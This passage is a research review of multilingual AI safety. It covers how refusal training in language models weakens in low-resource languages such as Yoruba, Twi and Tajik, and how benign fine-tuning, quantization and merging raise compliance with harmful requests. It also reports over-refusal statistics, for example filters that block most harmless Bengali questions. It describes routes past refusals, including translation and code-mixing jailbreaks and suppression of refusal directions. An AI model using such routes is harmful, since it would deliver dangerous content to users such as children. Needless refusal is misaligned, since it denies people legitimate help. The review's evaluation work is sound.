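Researchers first documented that safety training works less well in low-resource languages in hosted models. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, describe a 2023 experiment in which Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's refusals far more often than in English. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in well-covered ones, according to Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*.

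*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often open-weight models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the procedure on a larger Qwen model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows some of their results, in percent, with each model's size in billions of weights.

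| Language | Llama 3.1 (8) | Qwen2.5 (7) | Gemma 2 (9) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 | – |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 | – |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 | – |
| Belarusian | – | – | – | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | – | – | – | 87.9 |
| Tajik | – | – | – | 92.0 |

Yoruba, the only African language tested, has about 47 million native speakers, and every model complied with more than half of the harmful requests in it. Gemma 2 refused almost all harmful requests in English but complied with 56.6 percent in Yoruba, so an excellent English score is weak evidence of safety in a language like Yoruba. Factors other than the amount of available text also matter, since Llama 3.1 complied nearly three times as often in Korean as in Thai, even though Korean text is plentiful.

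These rates overstate how often the models gave harmful answers, because Ivanova counts any answer that is not a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, the larger Qwen model complied with about 24 percent of requests by this measure, but only 16 percent by a stricter measure of whether the request had succeeded. The difference is probably greater in languages the model handles worse. The 92 percent rate in Tajik shows that the model almost never refuses, but not that it gives usable instructions nine times out of ten.

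All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gemma 4 scored higher in Urdu than in English on KIDBench. The gap also looks smaller on some other tests. Mustafa and Wu cite the S-Eval benchmark, where safety scores fell from 55.85 percent in Chinese to 46.15 percent in Swahili. But older models are still in use. The Arapai pilot ran versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and their small size and age give a deployer no reason to expect better results than those in the table.

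### Looking for refusal inside the model

Oppong and colleagues studied what happens inside a model before it writes anything. They built a dataset called LoDNA by extending Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline, to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each request has a literal version, which is a machine translation corrected by native speakers, and a localised version, which native speakers reworded as people in the community would put it while keeping the harmful intent. If a model handled the literal version well but the localised one badly, its problem would be with local expression rather than the language as a whole.

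The measurement uses the model's hidden states. At each layer of its arithmetic, a model holds a long list of numbers for each fragment of text, and this list is the hidden state. Oppong and colleagues recorded the one for the last fragment of each request, at layer 16. They averaged it over many harmful English requests, averaged it again over many safe English requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the English refusal direction, which describes how the model's internal state shifts when a request is harmful. They then made the same subtraction within each African language, harmful minus safe, and asked how much of the English shift reappears there. Their measure is the signed retained component:

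retained component = 100 × (local shift · English shift) ÷ (English shift · English shift)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. As an invented example, with two numbers in each list instead of thousands, suppose the English averages are (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for safe ones. The English shift is (4, 2), and its product with itself is 16 + 4 = 20. If the Hausa averages are (1, 9) for harmful requests and (2, 6) for safe ones, the Hausa shift is (−1, 3). Its product with the English shift is −4 + 6 = 2, so the retained component is 2/20, or 10 percent.

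In this example, the model separates harmful from safe Hausa requests by a distance of about 3.2, compared with 4.5 in English, but mostly in a different direction. A Hausa shift of (0.4, 0.2) would also give 10 percent, even though it points in the same direction as the English shift and is only shorter. A negative result means that harmful requests move the model's state away from the English refusal direction.

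The table shows the retained components that Oppong and colleagues found, in percent, with the literal version first and the localised one second.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion) | 2.1 / 1.9 | −0.6 / −2.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 | 3.7 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | −1.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

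Eleven of the twelve pairs of language and model retain less than 10 percent, and about half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent. The native speakers also found Llama's refusals in Swahili comparatively good, which suggests that the measure reflects a real difference. Swahili's values were negative in the other two models, so whatever helped it was particular to Llama.

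Localising the requests made little difference. The literal and localised shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same direction. One reason may be that some pairs barely differ. In one Swahili pair, the localised version only replaces a formal word with a colloquial one. The result is therefore weak evidence that local idiom does not weaken safety behaviour.

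The study measures the internal geometry of models with seven or eight billion weights, not how often they give harmful answers, and Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They did calculate an average probability of about 1 percent that the models would begin with a standard refusal phrase, but that figure misses refusals in other words or in another language. The probability for Swahili was only 0.2 percent, even though the native speakers judged that Llama had declined an improper Swahili request in both versions.

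The low retained components may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the safe requests. The safe English examples came from a dataset of safety prompts, the safe Twi examples from a collection of translated sentences, and the safe examples in the other three languages from a general instruction dataset. The local shift may therefore include the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence, or between two writing styles, as well as the difference between harmful and safe requests. The models also break Amharic script into many tiny fragments, which may distort the hidden states whether or not a request is harmful.

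Comparison with a language in which refusal does carry over would help show how much these faults matter. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in Thai. The low African figures would mean a great deal if Thai scored 60 percent on the retained component, but much less if it also scored below 10 percent.

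### A shared mechanism that some languages fail to trigger

Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They extracted refusal directions in much the same way, but from requests they had translated so that the harmful and safe sets had the same content in every language. The resulting directions were nearly parallel. Suppressing the English direction made refusals collapse in the other languages too, and suppressing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance to or near zero in most languages. These interventions are stronger evidence than observation alone because they show that the direction affects what the model answers.

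Yet the same models complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' hidden states, which form two well-separated groups for harmful and harmless requests in English but lie closer together in other languages. A harmful request in those languages may therefore not shift the hidden state far enough to make the model refuse. Their measure of separation only partly supports this explanation. In Llama 3.1, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although the model refused nearly all harmful requests in German and almost none in Yoruba.

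Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 tested, so Ivanova asked whether the claim that refusal is universal resulted from the choice of languages. The refusal direction from Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, was nearly parallel to the English one and worked almost as well on other languages. Directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on any language, including their own. Transfer is therefore strong between languages in which the model already refuses, but it fails when the direction comes from a language in which the model does not refuse.

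The English direction still had an effect in the weak languages. Strengthening it cut compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. Wang and colleagues found that doing the same cut Gemma 2's compliance in Yoruba from 58 to 28 percent. At the layer where Ivanova measured it, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one, much as Oppong and colleagues found for Hausa. So the refusal mechanism may be present and at least partly working in a language whose own direction does not resemble the English one, while harmful requests in that language fail to trigger it.

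On this reading, the two sides mostly agree. Wang and colleagues show what happens when researchers activate the mechanism directly, and Oppong and colleagues show that requests in Twi or Amharic seldom activate it on their own. The choice of languages explains much, but not all, of the remaining difference, since Swahili did well in one model and badly in two others. The choice of layer may matter too. Ivanova found that the English direction was clearest at layer 30, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one between layers 35 and 40. A measurement at a single layer would not show this.

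Ivanova's evidence is also limited, since it comes from one model and no native speaker checked the translations. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to read them, and was least confident about the Bashkir.

If this account is right, connecting a language to an existing mechanism should be easier for developers than building a new one. Strengthening refusal in general is a crude way to do this because it may also make a model refuse harmless questions. It would also do little to help a child who needs an explanation or the name of someone to talk to.

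### What multilingual tests cover

The safety testing of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, covered far fewer languages than its training did. Its developers trained it on text in 1,811 languages and published the methods and data recipes along with the weights. To test multilingual safety, they used LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. None of them is African. The developers acknowledge that they could not test every language they trained on and that most safety work concentrates on English.

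Results were fairly even across the languages the developers could test. On crime and illegal activity, where lower scores are better, the version with 70 billion weights scored 39.1 in English, 40.8 in Bengali and 44.0 in Korean, its worst result. The version with eight billion weights did somewhat worse in all 12 languages, with scores from 42.5 in English to 47.4 in Malay. Training on many languages from the start may have kept the differences small, but similar scores can still all be mediocre, and these don't show that the pattern extends to Hausa or Twi. The developers also checked some high-risk uses by hand, including propaganda in low-resource languages, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release.

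Apertus's developers did not try to make the model resist determined attempts to get around its refusals, reasoning that others can undo the safety training of any open model. They leave that protection to whoever deploys it. Instead, they filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data, which later changes to the model cannot reverse. If a school used Apertus, the deployer would have to supply a safeguard that works in the school's language.

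Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability. Nine of the 10 ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Many researchers have evidently found ways to collect good test material in these languages, but few have done so for safety.

Most of the benchmarks mix original, translated and machine-generated text, and translation from English is the most common method. Translation can change what a test measures. Mustafa and Wu describe one team that tried to translate safety questions with ChatGPT, which refused to translate some and softened others. Another team found errors in 71 percent of its Bengali translations and cut that share to 12 percent with extra rounds of machine and human revision.

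Even a flawless translation would carry over English ideas of what counts as harm. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, adds seven local categories that standard lists lack, covering matters such as regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53 percent of the prompts in a Chinese benchmark built around local values, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent in two simpler Chinese tests. The harder test also used more adversarial wording, so local content cannot account for the whole difference, but the model's nearly perfect scores on the simpler tests still did not mean it would be safe on the harder one.

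Formal translations also don't reflect how people talk. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks don't account for dialect or code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or a sentence). IndoSafety found models markedly less safe in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian. In another test, attacks that mixed languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7 percent more often than attacks in English alone. Those attacks mixed languages to evade refusals, but a pupil in Kampala who mixes Luganda and English in ordinary conversation gives the model a similar kind of text. Hardly anyone has tested how models respond to this everyday use.

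Locally written tests can still be flawed. About two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic benchmark came from Egypt, and an African hate-speech dataset covering 15 languages has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of them. The review's own scores are also approximate. Mustafa and Wu rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, and when both rated the same 12 benchmarks, their scores matched only 51 percent of the time. They agreed well on whether a benchmark had local harm categories but poorly on whether its data was native.

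### The claim of a dual curse

Lucas and colleagues draw much of this together, arguing that speakers of low-resource languages face a "dual curse" of answers that are both more harmful and less relevant. If they are right, schools cannot assume that a model that is bad at Twi is too limited to be dangerous in it. Lucas and colleagues also reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that only 18 had meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

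Shen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova provide good support for the direction of the effect in the first half of the claim, but its size is less certain. Lucas and colleagues say that harmful answers rise from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages, and take both numbers from the GPT-4 test by Shen and colleagues. That test compared low-resource languages with nine well-covered ones, none of them English. The results Shen and colleagues list for nine low-resource languages average 30 percent, not 35, as a share of relevant answers only. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the main figures need independent replication. They also attribute to Shen and colleagues a finding about GPT-5, which was released after that study.

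The second half of the claim combines two problems. The first is that models often give irrelevant answers. The evidence for this is good, since only about three-quarters of GPT-4's answers in the low-resource languages were relevant. The second is that models refuse harmless requests, such as a Javanese student's question about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. As evidence, Lucas and colleagues again cite Shen and colleagues, who sent GPT-4 only harmful requests and so could not have measured how it treats harmless ones.

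Lucas and colleagues blame the original training and argue that safety training added afterwards cannot make up for it. To support this argument, they also tested 20 guards on 50 dialects of English. The guards classified 82.8 percent of texts correctly in standard American English and 67.1 percent on average in the dialects. Training on dialect examples almost closed the average gap, but for six communities the guards still missed harmful text more often, by about 6 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues emphasise this remaining gap, but the result also shows that later training fixed most of the problem, at least where the dialect and the standard language have so much in common. They prefer a remedy that they describe as an intervention during the original training. Their evidence for it is a 78 to 89 percent reduction in harm in Aya, a multilingual model, but Aya's makers call it "instruction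 finetuned", which means that it was trained further after the original training.

There is less evidence on refusals of harmless requests, because only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure them systematically. LinguaSafe found that Anthropic's Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was overcautious more often, so unsafe answers and overcaution do not always rise together. The most extreme figures are for filters that block any text that a model rates as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks look strange. In one test, such filters blocked 87.1 percent of harmless questions in Bengali.

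## How adapting a model changes its safety

Most of the results so far describe models as their developers released them, but someone has usually altered a model by the time it reaches a school laptop. Any alteration can cause safety drift, an intended or unintended change in the model's safety behaviour. People who fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards know that the developer's test results no longer apply, but someone who trains it on harmless questions in Chichewa has no warning that those results may not apply either.

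Safety drift also differs from a general loss of ability. A badly trained model may comply with fewer harmful requests only because it can no longer follow any requests, and its lower compliance rate would look like an improvement. Testers can tell the two apart only if they also measure how well the model handles ordinary tasks.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) describes two findings that Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. Training on a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and training on ordinary datasets could unintentionally weaken it. Those datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that a safety-trained model sits in a "safe basin", a range of weight settings within which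 it keeps its safety behaviour. Training for a new task can pull the weights out of this range, and harmless examples contain nothing that would pull them back.

### Fine-tuning, compression and merging

Adapters with little money tend to use three techniques, often on the same model.

The first is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes more memory than most small teams have. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large tables of weights by which it multiplies its internal state. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

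adapted matrix = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their product. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham adapted Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, by training 30.2 million numbers for about 78 minutes on a laptop. Such a small addition can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, because the product of B and A has the same dimensions as W and can shift every weight in it.

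Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The 16 values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. Nearly every weight has a tiny error like this. The 4-bit file is about a quarter of the size of the usual 16-bit version.

Merging blends the weights of two models that began as copies of the same one. If a weight is 0.10 in a general chat model and 0.20 in a model specialised in Chichewa, a blend of 40 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second gives 0.16. People who adapt models do this to combine the strengths of both without further training.

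### Hawkins and colleagues' 357 models

The largest test of harmless fine-tuning across languages is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with six models, which were Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They fine-tuned each with LoRA in nine languages, using three random seeds and one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 models. The six originals and 27 extra models for checking the training settings brought the total to 357.

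The training data consisted of 1,000 English instructions and answers that Google's Gemini model generated from examples in Dolly. The researchers checked that none concerned safety, then had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Every model therefore learned from roughly the same content.

Each model responded to the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 44 topics, before and after fine-tuning. It did so in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. Native speakers had reviewed all the translated requests and rewritten the faulty ones. Software translated the responses into English, and a judge model decided whether each one complied with the request.

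The four-billion-weight Gemma model hardly changed after fine-tuning in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet fine-tuning it in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English. A team that adapted it to Portuguese and repeated only the English test might well have concluded that it had become safer.

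Hawkins and colleagues give exact compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, which they fine-tuned at two strengths. The ratio α/r was 8 in the main experiment and 2 in a gentler version. Each table cell shows the percentage rate before fine-tuning, after the gentler version and after the stronger one.

| Model (billions of weights) | Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in the fine-tuning language |
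|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | English | 30.2 / 44.1 / 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 (1) | Portuguese | 30.2 / 36.8 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 42.5 / 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 (1) | Hindi | 30.2 / 44.8 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | English | 34.5 / 35.0 / 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | Portuguese | 34.5 / 42.1 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.9 / 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | Hindi | 34.5 / 43.0 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
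| Qwen3 (0.6) | English | 83.2 / 66.8 / 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 (0.6) | Portuguese | 83.2 / 68.6 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 47.9 / 43.0 |
| Qwen3 (0.6) | Hindi | 83.2 / 46.0 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 4.8 |

In the second row, the original Gemma model complied with about 78 of the 440 harmful requests in Portuguese. It complied with 187 after the gentler fine-tuning and 265 after the stronger one, though neither included any harmful examples.

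Fine-tuning sometimes made models less compliant with harmful requests. The small Qwen model became less compliant after fine-tuning in every language except Chinese. It also followed fewer harmless instructions, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general ability was collapsing. After five passes through the data, compliance often fell to zero across the models they studied, probably for the same reason. The larger Llama model became more compliant in English regardless of the training language, but when tested in the training language, it became more compliant for only four of the nine languages.

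Loss of ability does not explain the increases. In the small Gemma model, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply while compliance with harmless ones hardly changed, and the versions that scored higher on a short general-knowledge test tended to be more compliant. In the small Llama model, compliance rose as knowledge scores fell. Developers who adapt a model therefore cannot treat good scores on ordinary tasks, such as Swahili Gemma's translation scores, as evidence of safety.

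Compliance in languages other than English may have risen partly because the models became more capable. Most models initially complied less in those languages than in English, perhaps because they misunderstood some requests. Hawkins and colleagues raise this possibility but did not separate the original refusals from the misunderstandings. For a child, the result is the same either way, because the model now gives an answer it did not give before.

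The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the way each model internally separates harmful from harmless requests. English fine-tuning caused the largest shift in five of the six models, yet the English versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. Smaller shifts were associated with more compliance in the Llama models and more refusal in the larger Gemma and Qwen models, so someone adapting a model could not have judged the risk from the size of the internal change.

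None of the nine languages is African, and extrapolating from them is risky. In the small Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose most where text was plentiful. The weaker drift in languages with less text may simply reflect bad data, so it may not mean that Luganda or Twi would also see less drift. In Irish, the least-resourced of the nine, 17 percent of a sample of the training translations were inaccurate, and the back-translation of answers was accurate only 74 percent of the time. Tests on larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, covered only English and Hindi, and again compliance rose in Llama and fell in Qwen.

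### What BYOL's merging preserved

A more ambitious project did include an African language. *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"; Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa, the main everyday language of Malawi, and to Māori.

They began with the pretrained version of Gemma, which had been trained only to predict text. For Chichewa, they trained it further on about 433 million tokens of cleaned-up Chichewa text, English text, and English text they had translated into Chichewa. They then fine-tuned it on instructions and answers in both languages. They adjusted all the weights because LoRA gave weaker results in Chichewa, even at a rank of 512.

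The resulting Chichewa specialist lacked the training that had turned Gemma into a chat model, including its safety training. The researchers added this back by merging:

merged model = pretrained + α × (chat − pretrained) + β × (specialist − pretrained)

α and β are the shares of each change that the merged model keeps. The researchers set them to 0.4 and 0.6, so the formula reduces to 40 percent of the chat model plus 60 percent of the specialist. They chose this ratio because it gave the best average ability in Chichewa and English, not for its safety.

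Merging worked well for language ability. The merged four-billion-weight model averaged 50.9 percent on Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 percent for Google's chat model of the same size and 49.9 percent for one nearly seven times larger. It also recovered most of the other languages that the specialist model had partly lost.

The evidence on safety comes from three English benchmarks for social bias and toxic language. On ToxiGen, where higher is better, Google's four-billion-weight chat model scored 81.5, the Chichewa specialist 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. On a test of toxic output, where lower is better, they scored 0.35, 4.79 and 1.44 respectively. The merged model therefore made up most of the gap between the specialist and the chat model, although its toxicity score was still about four times the chat model's. At 12 billion weights, the merged model scored slightly higher than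 the original chat model on ToxiGen, but its toxicity score was again about four times as high.

These benchmarks do not measure whether the model declines harmful requests, and none is in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues say that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages, and that later training can reverse a model's safety training. They call for local test data on harmful requests, bias and toxicity, and for guards built for individual languages or small language families. Their results are also weak evidence that Crane AI Labs' primary school model is safe, because the company merged two models that both came from its own Luganda training, whereas the BYOL team merged in Google's original chat model.

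### Compression and refusal

Compression matters even to a school that never fine-tunes a model, because the version that fits on its laptops is probably compressed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that earlier research on how compression affects safety gave mixed results and was mostly in English.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a compressed model that still writes well is also still safe. The tests covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Kadadekar calls these cases "hidden danger" because anyone who checked only the writing would have approved them. The worst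 cases were two compressed versions of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model.

The table groups the results by format. In the first six formats, the number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are four-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The last column gives the largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points, as measured by an AI judge.

| Format | Models tested | Hidden-danger cases | Largest change in refusal |
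|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

A second AI judge re-marked a large sample of the answers, and all nine cases remained. The test requests were all in English.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked why such results vary so much and tested three models with three to four billion weights. A standard four-bit version of Qwen2.5 was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer that the tester had started. In the same format, Llama 3.2 complied less often with prompts designed to get around refusals (34.8 percent, down from 45.0), but also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. Qwen3 showed no significant change.

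To find the cause, Kaya altered the original weights by the same amount as the rounding had, but in random patterns. On average, these alterations hardly changed compliance. Reversing the actual rounding errors changed compliance in the opposite direction, and doubling them made the change larger. The effect therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding, so two files of the same size can behave differently. Even half of Llama's rounding error cut compliance by 5.8 percentage points, while making almost no difference on a standard test of how well the model predicts text.

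In both studies, eight-bit versions stayed close to the original, and neither study found a large change from Q4_K_M, a common format for running models locally. Their results for GPTQ differed. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 refused 21 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, while Kaya's complied with 5 points fewer. The studies used different prompts and compression software, and either could explain the difference. A deployer who knows only a model's name and format cannot tell which result to expect.

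There is less evidence for other languages, and it mostly concerns ability rather than safety. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that three-bit compression damaged text prediction more in other languages than in English, especially in those with non-Latin scripts. That is a reason to worry about Amharic, which has a non-Latin script. People adapting a model could try to limit the damage by guiding the compression with text in the target language, but *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no significant gain in Norwegian from using Norwegian text instead of English.

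Compression can also be used to repair safety behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a method that does this by adjusting the rounding. It took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with seven billion weights. A small organisation adapting a model could therefore use the method, provided it knew that the model needed repair.

### Are poor training settings to blame?

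Kim and colleagues argue that poor training technique causes the loss of safety that researchers have treated as an inevitable result of harmless fine-tuning. In their experiments, which included the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, better choices of batch size, learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step) and similar settings cut the rate of unsafe answers after such fine-tuning from about 16 to about 5 percent, with no loss of usefulness. Averaging the weights over the course of training brought the rate down to about 3 percent. They also found that one instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no loss of safety even without these changes.

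Other work supports part of their case. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) also reports more harmful answers at higher learning rates. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues point out that researchers often run such experiments only once, with one group of settings, so their results are hard to compare. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment used strong settings.

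In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that some trade-off between safety and new capability is unavoidable. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples left models complying with more than half of harmful requests, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with safety training. Neither paper rules out that careful fine-tuning settings could keep the loss of safety small.

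When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the small Gemma model in Portuguese, a gentler setting reduced the rise in compliance from 41.8 points to 6.6 in English, but only from 42.6 points to 24.8 in Portuguese. In Hindi, the rise was about the same at both settings. Someone adapting a model who adjusted the settings until the English score looked good could therefore leave most of the rise in compliance in the language that people will use.

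The size of the change to the weights does not fully explain the drift in safety after fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no rise in flagged Korean answers when they changed Tiny Aya's weights randomly by as much as fine-tuning had. They reduced the drift with two repairs: mixing the model's own refusals into the training data, and adjusting each training step to protect those refusals.

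The objection is partly right, because drift is often larger than it needs to be and whoever adapts the model can reduce it by taking care. But a school seldom knows what settings that person used, and settings that work well in English may not work well enough in Swahili. If the outcome depends this much on technique, there is more reason to test the adapted model itself.

### Which changes void an earlier test

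Any fine-tuning should void an earlier safety result, even if the data was harmless and the adapter trained only a small share of the model's weights. One pass through 1,000 ordinary examples doubled the small Gemma model's compliance in English. Fine-tuning should void the result in every language, because changes in one language did not predict changes in another.

Merging a model with another should also void its earlier safety result. Blending in the original chat model is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that this preserves safety covers only bias and toxicity in English.

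An eight-bit compressed copy can reasonably keep the safety result of the exact model it came from, at least in English, because neither Kadadekar nor Kaya found a substantial change at that precision. At four bits or fewer, the result should not carry over until someone has tested the compressed file and its uncompressed original with the same requests and compared the rates. Q4_K_M has the best record among the four-bit formats, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six models in that format after checking its safety directly.

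Google's tests no longer applied to Swahili Gemma once Crane AI Labs had fine-tuned the model. Testing the uncompressed version in Swahili would give Crane AI Labs a baseline for the eight levels of precision it offers. It would then need to compare each smaller file with that version, including the one it recommends to most users.

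## How far automatic safety scores can be trusted

Comparing an adapted model with its original means marking many answers. Hawkins and colleagues' experiment alone produced well over 150,000, far more than a small team could read, so testers leave most of the marking to software. The simplest programs search each answer for phrases that usually signal a refusal. Others translate the answer into English and mark the translation. A guard, or a general-purpose model acting as a judge, can also label the answer in its original language. Native speakers can read the answers instead, but this is slower. Each method can fail in a low-resource language, and the errors can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

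### Refusal phrases

A phrase search costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check why it marked an answer as it did. But it only works if the tester knows which phrases appear in the model's refusals. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) shows how much can go wrong. The benchmark has 14 harmful requests in each of Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala (a Nigerian language with about two million speakers), with English requests for comparison. Faruna tested one hosted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported that it refused about 90 percent of the requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala.

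The scoring program searched every answer for English phrases such as "apologize" and "cannot assist". Faruna acknowledges that if the model declined in Igala, the program would probably count the answer as compliance. The program also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, so it could count a short, garbled reply as safe. The published rates do not show which error was larger.

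The requests differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt, while the others used cultural settings such as folklore or a royal court. Faruna concludes that language mattered most, but gives no figures for culturally framed requests in English, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of language from that of framing.

Faruna summarises the results with a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift:

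drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, Faruna's definition gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or about 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the plain difference, 0.90 − 0.35, and the values for the other three languages are also plain differences. Applying the definition leaves the languages in the same order, but it does not support the claim that the model lost 55 percent of its refusal behaviour in Igala.

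With 14 requests, each answer changes the refusal rate by seven percentage points. If "about 35 percent" means five refusals, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 13 to 65 percent. The order of the four languages, which Faruna attributes to how much text exists in each, could easily be due to chance. The gap between English and Igala is too large to be due to chance, and Faruna describes one harmful answer in each African language. The model probably did behave worse, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much or whether language was the reason.

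A trained refusal detector does not depend on a list of phrases. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested one on their dataset of requests and answers in ten African languages, and its F1 score was below 70. F1 combines the share of refusals that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The team's own detector scored above 90 and found more refusals in the African-language answers of the models they tested. A model's reported refusal rate can therefore change when only the detector changes.

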